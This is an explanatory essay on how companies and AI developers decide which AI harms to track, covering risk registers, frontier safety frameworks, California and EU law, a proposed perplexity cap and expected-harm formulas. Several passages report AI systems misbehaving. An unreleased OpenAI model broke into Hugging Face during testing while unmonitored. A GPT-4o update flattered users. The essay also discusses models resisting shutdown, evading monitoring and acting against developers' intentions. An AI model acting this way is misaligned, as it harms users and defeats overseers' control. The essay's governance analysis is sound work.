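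Discrimination has an especially convenient measure. Under a common rule of thumb, a selection process is suspect if the lowest group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. A hiring tool that accepts 50% of men and 35% of women has a ratio of 70% and fails. A risk officer can record 80% as the tolerance limit in a risk register. Because American regulators use the same rule to screen employers for discrimination, the officer can also tell the board what may happen if the tool falls below that limit.

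Few harms have anything this complete. Only 27% of the measures in the review had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few papers discussed where to set a threshold. For example, a transparency measure might require explanations to be "stable" without specifying how stable. The review would give a manager little help with power centralisation. Its measures of economic loss mostly compare how a system treats different groups, for example in approving loans, and its measures of harm to society don't cover politics or the economy.

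The harm that companies acknowledge most therefore corresponds to fairness, the principle with the most measures. None of the top 100 mention power centralisation, for which the review offers little. This does not mean that measures decide what companies acknowledge. Researchers may have worked on fairness because of the same lawsuits and scandals that worried companies. The measures also come from academic papers, which a company does not need in order to count its losses from fraud.

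### Other reasons for silence

Many companies may have nothing to do with a particular risk. A mining company, for example, has no obvious reason to discuss toxic chatbot replies. Companies in mining, construction and most kinds of manufacturing acknowledged 0.6 risks on average, compared with 7.1 in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. Of the top 100 companies, 9% acknowledged toxic content as a risk, but 39% of those in sectors that the experts rated extremely vulnerable to it did.

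Many of the largest 1,000 companies probably don't acknowledge certain AI risks because those risks aren't relevant to their business. This would also explain why companies in more vulnerable sectors acknowledge more, so that finding can't show whether a company that acknowledges less is ignoring harm to others or has no connection with the harm. The developers' silence is harder to explain this way, because 11 of the 13 did not acknowledge misalignment, which is plainly relevant to a company that builds general-purpose AI.

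Lawyers may also advise a company to say little, since an admission can become evidence in court. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability discourages companies from admitting technical flaws. But if this were the main reason for silence, companies would say least about the harms that people can most easily sue over, such as discrimination.

Caution explains how companies write about AI risks better than it explains which risks they choose to mention. A company that describes bias vaguely, as something that might happen, reveals little and can point to the warning if shareholders later complain. Many passages in the filings are written this way. However, caution may explain why companies don't mention power centralisation, because a dominant company that called its own power dangerous would be helping the competition authorities.

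Public documents are also an imperfect guide to what a company does. A company may work on a risk without mentioning it, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. In the MIT study, 71 of the top 100 companies described at least one measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three reported a measure without naming a specific risk. Before publication, the researchers emailed 173 companies to let them correct the record. Only 16 replied, so the researchers learned little about what the others do in private.

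The choice of documents affects the developers' results most. Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards, which describe a single AI model and often the tests that its developer ran on it. A developer that discussed misalignment only in its model cards would count as not acknowledging that risk.

The sample includes only companies that were publicly traded in December 2025, so it omits several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were all private. The 15% for misalignment describes large listed companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, most of which make their money from products other than AI. It does not cover firms whose main business is building advanced AI. Anthropic has since warned investors about existential risk in its prospectus.

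### Turning safety work into clicks

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI, a broad label for efforts to make AI fair, safe and accountable. The interviewees came from 19 organisations, and most of the interviews took place in late 2019. Staff in product teams said they often had to express their work in standard metrics such as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), which did not always fit. Employers most commonly judged the interviewees on whether their work brought in revenue.

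Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and some struggled to fit it into their performance reviews. To get support, they looked for arguments that managers already accepted. Some said fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out.

Companies' responsible AI work has since shifted from improvised efforts by a few enthusiasts to specialist jobs, internal policies and routine fairness tests, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies of practitioners it reviews, published between 2019 and August 2025, report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. The complaint is as common in recent studies as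 in early ones.

The arguments that win support have changed less. According to Deng and colleagues, staff appeal to long-term profit, reputation, customer demand and regulation. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it. Customers are unlikely to ask an engineer to test whether a model could help to make a virus. Some practitioners also worry that a company persuaded by the profit argument will adopt only the practices that improve its image.

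These accounts describe the pressure that the business-metrics explanation predicts, but also other pressures. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle (2025)*, based on interviews with 26 practitioners, found that fairness often ranked below a model's effectiveness, delivery deadlines and new features. Deadlines are separate from revenue targets, so a company with no rule about metrics might neglect fairness just as much. More than 120 of the papers in the review by Deng and colleagues found another obstacle, which is that even staff assigned to responsible AI often lacked the training to do it well.

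The interviewees also had a stake in the answer. People in most departments think their work deserves more money, and those who work on responsible AI seldom see the other requests their managers turned down. Rakova and colleagues found some participants through others, which may have brought in people with similar complaints.

When asked to describe an ideal future, the interviewees wanted companies to include responsible AI in product teams' KPIs, although some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. Two recent studies in the review found that a few companies had since made good documentation of how AI systems perform part of some employees' KPIs. This kept those employees doing a laborious task that earlier staff had done only if they cared about it.

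None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring a KPI. The two disclosure studies did not record which companies had such a rule, and the people interviewed faced revenue targets, deadlines and staff shortages at the same time. Only two of the 161 studies in the review used a controlled experiment. To isolate the effect, a company could keep the requirement for some teams, drop it for others at random, and count which risks got an owner and a budget in each group. Hong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bonuses in Chinese factories, but they could count the defects afterwards. A company that neglected a rare risk might see no difference for years.

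## Which harms AI developers' safety frameworks track

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a test finds one. These frameworks give a rare risk an owner and a budget without tying it to a business figure. A manager who wants to test whether a model could help someone make a virus can point to the framework instead of estimating what the virus would cost the company. But each developer has to decide which abilities to include, and its conditions for including them leave out many harms.

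### Dangerous abilities instead of losses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets capability thresholds by starting from a severe harm to the world and working back to what a model would have to be able to do to cause it. It has thresholds in three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI will not release it without adequate safeguards. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

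The difference from a performance figure is clearest next to the invented retailer's refund risk.

| | Refund advice in the retailer's register | Biological weapons in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | $100,000 in losses to the company | Attacks that kill or gravely injure thousands of people |
| What staff measure | Share of answers that contradict the refund rules | How much the model helps someone with basic training to make a known biological threat |
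| Trigger | 2% | Meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 |
| Consequence | Staff take over refund questions | No release until safeguards are adequate |

Nothing in the right-hand column depends on what an attack would cost OpenAI, so the company's limited ability to pay does not lower the assessed risk. An attack also doesn't need to have happened before to count. OpenAI notes that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized", whose likelihood would be zero if estimated from a company's own records. OpenAI does not multiply likelihood by an impact score, so the virus can't rank below a faulty help page.

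OpenAI runs most of its tests automatically. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might get around the refusals. They compare its scores with levels they set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. Executives can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

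Business considerations can return at this stage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard OpenAI does not quantify. OpenAI may also accept weaker safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

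In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A dashboard of revenue and costs would have shown these measures as losses. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, in *Path to Astra*.

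There was another reason to slow down besides the threshold. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A threshold protects people only if the developer tests for the ability in time and applies the safeguards wherever the model runs.

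### Five conditions for entry

OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

1. Plausible: someone can describe a chain of causes that leads from the ability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
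4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

An engineered virus meets all five criteria. Most of the other invented harms would fail at least one if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion.

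| Harm | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Triage software sends a patient home to die | Severe: the deaths come one at a time, years apart |
| Voice-cloning fraud takes $50 million a year from pensioners | Severe: it would take 4,000 such products to reach $200 billion in a year |
| A shopping assistant costs users $200 million a year | Severe: the losses would take 1,000 years to reach $200 billion, and the company could refund them |
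| AI concentrates power in whoever controls it | Measurable: a test of one model can't show who will control it or what they will do |

The severity condition excludes more harms than any other. OpenAI set it high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. Separating the two is reasonable, because in a single risk register dozens of frequent small losses compete for attention with one rare disaster. But the condition also excludes serious harms, such as an accident that kills 500 people.

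OpenAI's measurability condition is the one most like a company's demand for a performance figure, although OpenAI wants to measure what a model can do rather than what a harm would cost. An ability that could contribute to severe harm but fails one of the conditions can still become a "Research Category", for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, whereas an ordinary company may do no work on a risk without a figure.

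The fifth condition has two alternatives, so a slow harm can meet it if the harm is irreversible. A slow harm that people could repair at any point does not meet it, even if nobody ever repairs it. Growing dependence on chatbots might be an example, since a user can in principle stop using them at any time.

### Nuclear weapons, autonomy and persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". The April 2025 revision introduced the five conditions and changed three of the categories.

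OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories because, it says, the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the problem fully without access to secrets. Yet its analysis suggests that nuclear risks are "likely to be of substantially greater severity" (presumably than radiological ones, which it discusses in the same passage). OpenAI therefore stopped tracking one of the gravest harms on its list largely because it couldn't measure the risk well. It still trains its models to refuse to help with such weapons and tests whether they do.

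OpenAI divided model autonomy into three parts. It now tracks self-improvement, and it moved the other two to the Research Categories because its threat models for them were not mature enough. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The other is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. If a model reaches the High level in a Tracked Category, OpenAI still also requires a report on safeguards against the model itself acting contrary to its developers' intentions.

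OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It says the framework covers only severe harms as it defines them, that persuasion does not meet the criteria, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It does not say which of the five conditions persuasion fails. Severity is the most likely, because a swayed election may kill nobody and has no agreed monetary value. Persuasion may also fail other conditions, since it tends to work gradually and propaganda existed long before 2021.

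OpenAI relies on other policies instead, which it lists in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and in the framework itself. Its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its products, investigates covert influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws that help people see where a picture or video came from.

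These policies let OpenAI stop the propagandists it catches. Unlike the old category, they do not set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would hold back a model. They also focus on people who misuse a model for politics, but a model can mislead someone even when nobody is using it for propaganda. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update ten days after it published the new framework.

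Critics objected at once. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, argued that the change ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people under authoritarian rule.

Researchers can measure persuasion, at least in part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain changed when they discussed political issues with language models. OpenAI could reply that a shift in opinion is not a severe harm, and that the effect on a country depends on who sends the messages, who reads them and what rival campaigns do. No test before release can settle those questions, but nor can one settle the equivalent questions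 about nuclear weapons, which OpenAI kept in the framework as a research topic.

### What other developers include

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Both companies had seen much the same research on persuasion, so they probably disagreed about what a framework is for.

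Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and on AI that can automate AI research. For some time it also listed cyber operations as an ability under investigation, without a threshold. Anthropic removed this category in February 2026, but the separate framework it published in December 2025 to comply with California law covers cyberattacks.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that it based its own conditions for tracking a risk partly on Meta's. Four of OpenAI's five conditions are close to Meta's, and OpenAI added the fifth, that a risk be measurable.

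A developer writes its own framework, much as a company writes its own risk register, and can remove a category when it likes. Competition may influence that choice, since a threshold burdens a developer more when its next model is about to reach it than when the ability is years away. None of these changes proves a competitive motive, and OpenAI kept its cyber category until Astra reached the highest level in it.

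### How the law changes the list

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

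The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, systemic risk, which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other risks. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show its compliance another way.

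| Document | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Loss of control or self-improvement | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Self-improvement | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
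| Californian law | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful oversight | Yes | No |

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers the four risks in the European code, including manipulation, so OpenAI restored manipulation to its published list thirteen months after removing persuasion.

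Manipulation is back on OpenAI's list, but without a threshold. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A law can thus require a developer to list a harm before anyone has a good test for it, which leaves a manager with no score to consult when deciding whether to release a model. The new list also includes nuclear weapons, but OpenAI repeats that it can't fully study them and says that it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

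The legal definition also lowered the threshold for how large a harm must be. OpenAI's new document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident, while its older Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars. California's definition also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's wording leaves out. An accident like the one at Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured 180, falls far below the Preparedness Framework's casualty threshold but could meet California's if enough of the injuries were serious.

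California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident matters as much as its numerical cut-off. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides in a year, each after a different conversation, the total would be ten times the cut-off, but no single incident would come near it. By contrast, a model that helped a terrorist kill 51 people at once would meet California's definition. The European definition has no single-incident rule. This makes it better suited to diffuse harm but harder for a company to apply, because nobody has fixed how large an effect on "society as a whole" has to be.

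### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

OpenAI may change its list of tracked harms again. In its August statement on Astra, it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release and to better reflect future models. Journalists called this a rewrite.

The new version does not appear to have come out by early December. The September announcement of Astra's rating still links to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, sets out early guidelines for structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue, and says the company is still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. These documents deal with how OpenAI contains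 a dangerous model, and give little sign of whether persuasion or other slow harms will return to the list.

### One number for every risk

In November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. This kind of limit would not need a list of harms. Developers would agree on the limits together and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

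Such a limit needs a yardstick. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of pᵢ, its loss over N tokens is the average

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

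and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A lower figure means better predictions. The measure describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

According to *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gives the right token rose from 40% to 45%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, associates this seemingly small change with the arrival of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Under his proposal, developers could agree not to go below a given loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Abu-Fadel points out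 that Pachocki names no limit, no standard for monitoring and nobody to verify compliance.

A general limit would slow the development of dangerous abilities that any list would miss, because nobody has thought of them or nobody can test for them, as well as those in the Tracked Categories. It also isn't tied to a company's profits. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

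Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer could train a model so that its loss looks worse but it is no less capable, at almost no cost. Third, under such a limit, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which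 Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the third problem, that developers who face a cap on one way of improving an AI model will put more effort into the other. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best ones (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading developers, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, and developers under a cap would probably try harder at the methods it left open.

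Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies are also difficult to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. If two models predict a document equally well, but the second divides it into 10% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.80 per token for the first is equivalent to 0.89 for the second. That difference is most of the gap between 0.80 and GPT-4's higher loss. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but not the effect of different training data.

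Kaplan would therefore add three measures: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports on AI's share of research, oversight of AI agents, and use of computing power. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) similarly calls for giving AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring at least as much attention as the usual scores.

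All these figures measure ability or control, and some harms depend on neither. The update to GPT-4o flattered users even though the model was not especially capable, and a voice-cloning product can be used to defraud pensioners even if it can do nothing else. Persuasion depends partly on ability, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, a gain that its pretraining loss would not show.

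### Harms that neither list catches

Registers and safety frameworks miss different harms, so a developer that keeps both will notice more than a company with only one. The four kinds of harm compare roughly as follows.

| Kind of harm | In a register based on business figures | In a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Often missing, because the company has no cases | Included if it is severe enough and a test can detect the ability behind it |
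| Diffuse | Often missing, because few people complain | Usually missing, because it is gradual or causes no single large incident |
| Third-party | Included only as a cost to the company | Included if thousands of people could die or the damage is enormous |
| Catastrophic | Included at no more than the company can lose, or ranked too low on a grid | Included if it is sudden or irreversible and a test can detect the ability behind it |

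Two groups of harms tend to escape both. The first is medium-sized harms to outsiders. Suppose voice-cloning fraud grew until it cost pensioners $1 billion a year. With an internalised share of 4%, the company would record a loss of $40 million, which might not justify expensive checks. The fraud would reach only 0.5% of the $200 billion a year threshold, and because it consists of thousands of separate calls, it would not meet California's definition either. Medical software that kills one patient every few years is a smaller example.

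The other group consists of slow changes to society, such as the concentration of power or a loss of skills. Developers do not have to pay for these harms, and testers cannot find them by examining one model. They could still be among the largest harms. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated power centralisation among the five most severe AI risks.

Developers may still work on a harm that is missing from both lists. OpenAI has teams that investigate fraud and influence operations, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests without making it a Tracked Category. The European code also requires signatories to consider risks beyond the four it names, which could include some slow harms to society. But a team that works on such a harm usually has no threshold that would stop a release, so it has to compete for money with every other project.

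## Ways to keep unmeasured harms in the decision

A company that wants to catch more of these harms can change its metric, for example by counting losses to everyone instead of only its own. Managers can then still rank proposals on one scale, but only for harms that somebody can estimate. The company can also make some decisions without a metric, by ruling out certain actions or by requiring whoever wants to launch a product to argue that it is safe. This approach can cover harms that nobody can estimate, but it gives managers less guidance on how much to spend on protection.

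### Counting the harm to everyone

Expected harm to society is the probability of a harm multiplied by its full size, whoever suffers it. For the invented virus, it was $100 million a year, compared with $5 million in the developer's own accounts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a formula for estimating it when criminals misuse a model. They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and calculate for each one

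expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Criminals were active before AI, so the next step is to subtract what they would have done without it and add up the differences:

extra harm = Σ (harm with AI − harm without AI)

Suppose fraudsters use voice cloning to call pensioners in a grandson's voice and companies' finance departments in the chief executive's voice.

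| Pathway | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners, without AI | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | $4,000 | $20 million |
| Pensioners, with AI | 1,400,000 | 1.25% | $4,000 | $70 million |
| Finance departments, without AI | 10,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Finance departments, with AI | 12,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $48 million |

The extra harm is $50 million to pensioners plus $28 million to companies, or $78 million a year. The voice-cloning company valued the harm to pensioners at $2 million in its register because that was all it expected to pay.

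Anterola and colleagues then multiply the extra harm by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 if any paying customer can use it. If the company's $5 million consent checks stopped 60% of both kinds of fraud, the factor would fall to 0.4 and the extra harm to about $31 million. The checks would save other people $47 million, so a manager who had to count everyone's losses would approve them.

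The same arithmetic includes diffuse harms once somebody has measured them. If the shopping assistant's 100 million users lose $2 each, the total is $200 million, whether or not anyone complains. The arithmetic also removes the cap that limited liability puts on catastrophic harms. But it can't help with the concentration of power, since nobody knows what would count as an attempt or how to value a successful one.

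### Cyberattacks, viruses and automated research

Anterola and colleagues applied their method to three risks that the main AI developers track, and got a dollar figure for only one.

For cyberattacks, they started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten pathways and estimated how much Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each. On the largest pathway, phishing for passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI. They guessed that the model would add 20% more attempts, that 12% of those would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000, which comes to $19.2 billion.

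| Who can use the model | Extra harm a year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download and modify | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Any customer | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
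| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from less skilled attackers, through phishing, fraudulent emails, common malware and ransomware against small firms. The estimate for more advanced attackers is based on a test in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. A model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion of harm by this calculation. A developer that used the total to set priorities would therefore put much of its effort into preventing everyday fraud, which safety frameworks mostly leave out.

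But that split is an assumption. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten pathways' values to add up to $500 billion, and they say most of their inputs are their own rough estimates. Two of their methods for estimating the success rate of advanced attacks give 60% and 8.4%. They leave out AI's help to defenders, which makes the total too high. They also leave out AI's help with attacks that criminals would have attempted anyway, which makes the total too low.

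They therefore propose that developers add safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, regardless of the dollar figure. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with their chosen interval, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition. Ten attempts can also miss a real ability, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing all ten.

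A common trigger would still have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. GPT-5.5 reached the High cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework, which led to new safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of getting through each one. If a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 0.1% chance of completing everything after that, its overall chance is 0.05%. An AI model that made the planning perfect would only double that chance, to 0.1%, while a model that also helped in the laboratory could raise it much further. But no one has a record of such attacks from which to estimate the probabilities, so experts have to guess, and later events can't correct their guesses the way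 they can for cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to give a figure, which leaves the formula unable to quantify a rare and catastrophic harm, the kind a register most needs help with.

The third risk is that AI speeds up AI research, which could cause harm in many ways at once. The proposed trigger is based on the speed of progress instead of harm, and is set at five times the normal rate for at least three months. This figure is derived from the developers' own thresholds. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubled rate, which over a year gives one extra year of progress. OpenAI's refers to five times the normal rate for "several months", and three months at that rate also gives one extra year (4 × 0.25 years).

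Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best model gained 16 points on a general index of ability in 134 days. That is about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16, and it did not reach the trigger. If that pace had lasted a year and AI had caused it, it would have exceeded Anthropic's own threshold of a doubling. But the index cannot show what caused an acceleration, and it shows one only after it has happened.

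### Should the estimate decide?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers use risk estimates but not rely on them alone to make decisions. A developer would first set a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It would then work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. Staff would mostly test for capability, which they can measure more reliably than risk.

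Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in estimating the risk as well. If a developer expresses the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, it can avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting an equal danger from the other. And if it sets the limit before it sees the estimate, it can't easily talk itself into accepting whatever risk its new model poses.

However, a fixed limit gives a developer a reason to produce a low estimate. In the cyber calculation, the figure for vetted customers is $0.32 billion, which Anterola and colleagues compare with a benchmark of $1 billion. They had to guess how many criminals get past the vetting, and if slightly more than three times as many did, the figure would exceed the benchmark. A developer whose launch depended on the result could choose the lower guess, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. Koessler and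 colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that developers ask different experts about different steps of an attack so that no single expert controls the total.

An estimate that only informs a decision has the opposite problem, because executives can read it and go ahead anyway. Koessler and colleagues propose intermediate consequences, such as requiring the developer to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, if the estimate exceeds the limit. This seems right for cyberattacks while the estimates span a factor of ten. A company with thousands of observed cases, like the retailer with its refund errors, can base the decision on the figure alone.

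### Writing down what nobody can score

In its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. It also warns that a risk that can't be measured is not necessarily low or high. Following this advice takes a risk officer almost no time or money, and it works for all four kinds of harm, since even the concentration of power can be listed in a risk register.

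One objection is that managers will ignore a row without a score, because sorting a spreadsheet by score ranks only the rows that have one. NIST also cannot penalise a company that files the list and forgets it. Lawyers may even advise against writing a list, because it could be read as an admission.

A company can answer part of the objection by assigning an owner and required actions to a harm it hasn't scored. Suppose the retailer's register has this entry for leaked addresses: "Likelihood unknown, because no leak has happened. Owner: head of engineering. One engineer tests for leaks every Friday. If the chatbot gains access to new customer data, the change waits until the owner signs a test report." The entry has no exposure figure, but it commits the company to spending a fifth of an engineer's salary on testing and accepting some launch delays.

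The signature can become a formality, especially if the head of engineering has a launch target. The retailer also cannot do this for every imaginable harm. Fifty such entries would occupy ten engineers full-time, so someone would still have to rank the entries.

### Limits that no gain can offset

Regulators of dangerous industries rule out some risks regardless of the benefits. Koessler and colleagues give examples from aviation and nuclear power. Under American guidance, the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is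 "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A safeguard may therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

These limits protect third parties, and they cover harms too rare for a company's own records. But someone still has to estimate the risk. By the rule of three, confirming a failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This works when the systems fail for unrelated reasons. AI models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so a company can't safely multiply their error rates.

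A limit on the risk to each person can also permit a large total harm. A chatbot with 100 million users could cause 100 deaths a year among them if each user's annual risk of death from it were one in a million, a level that British nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable.

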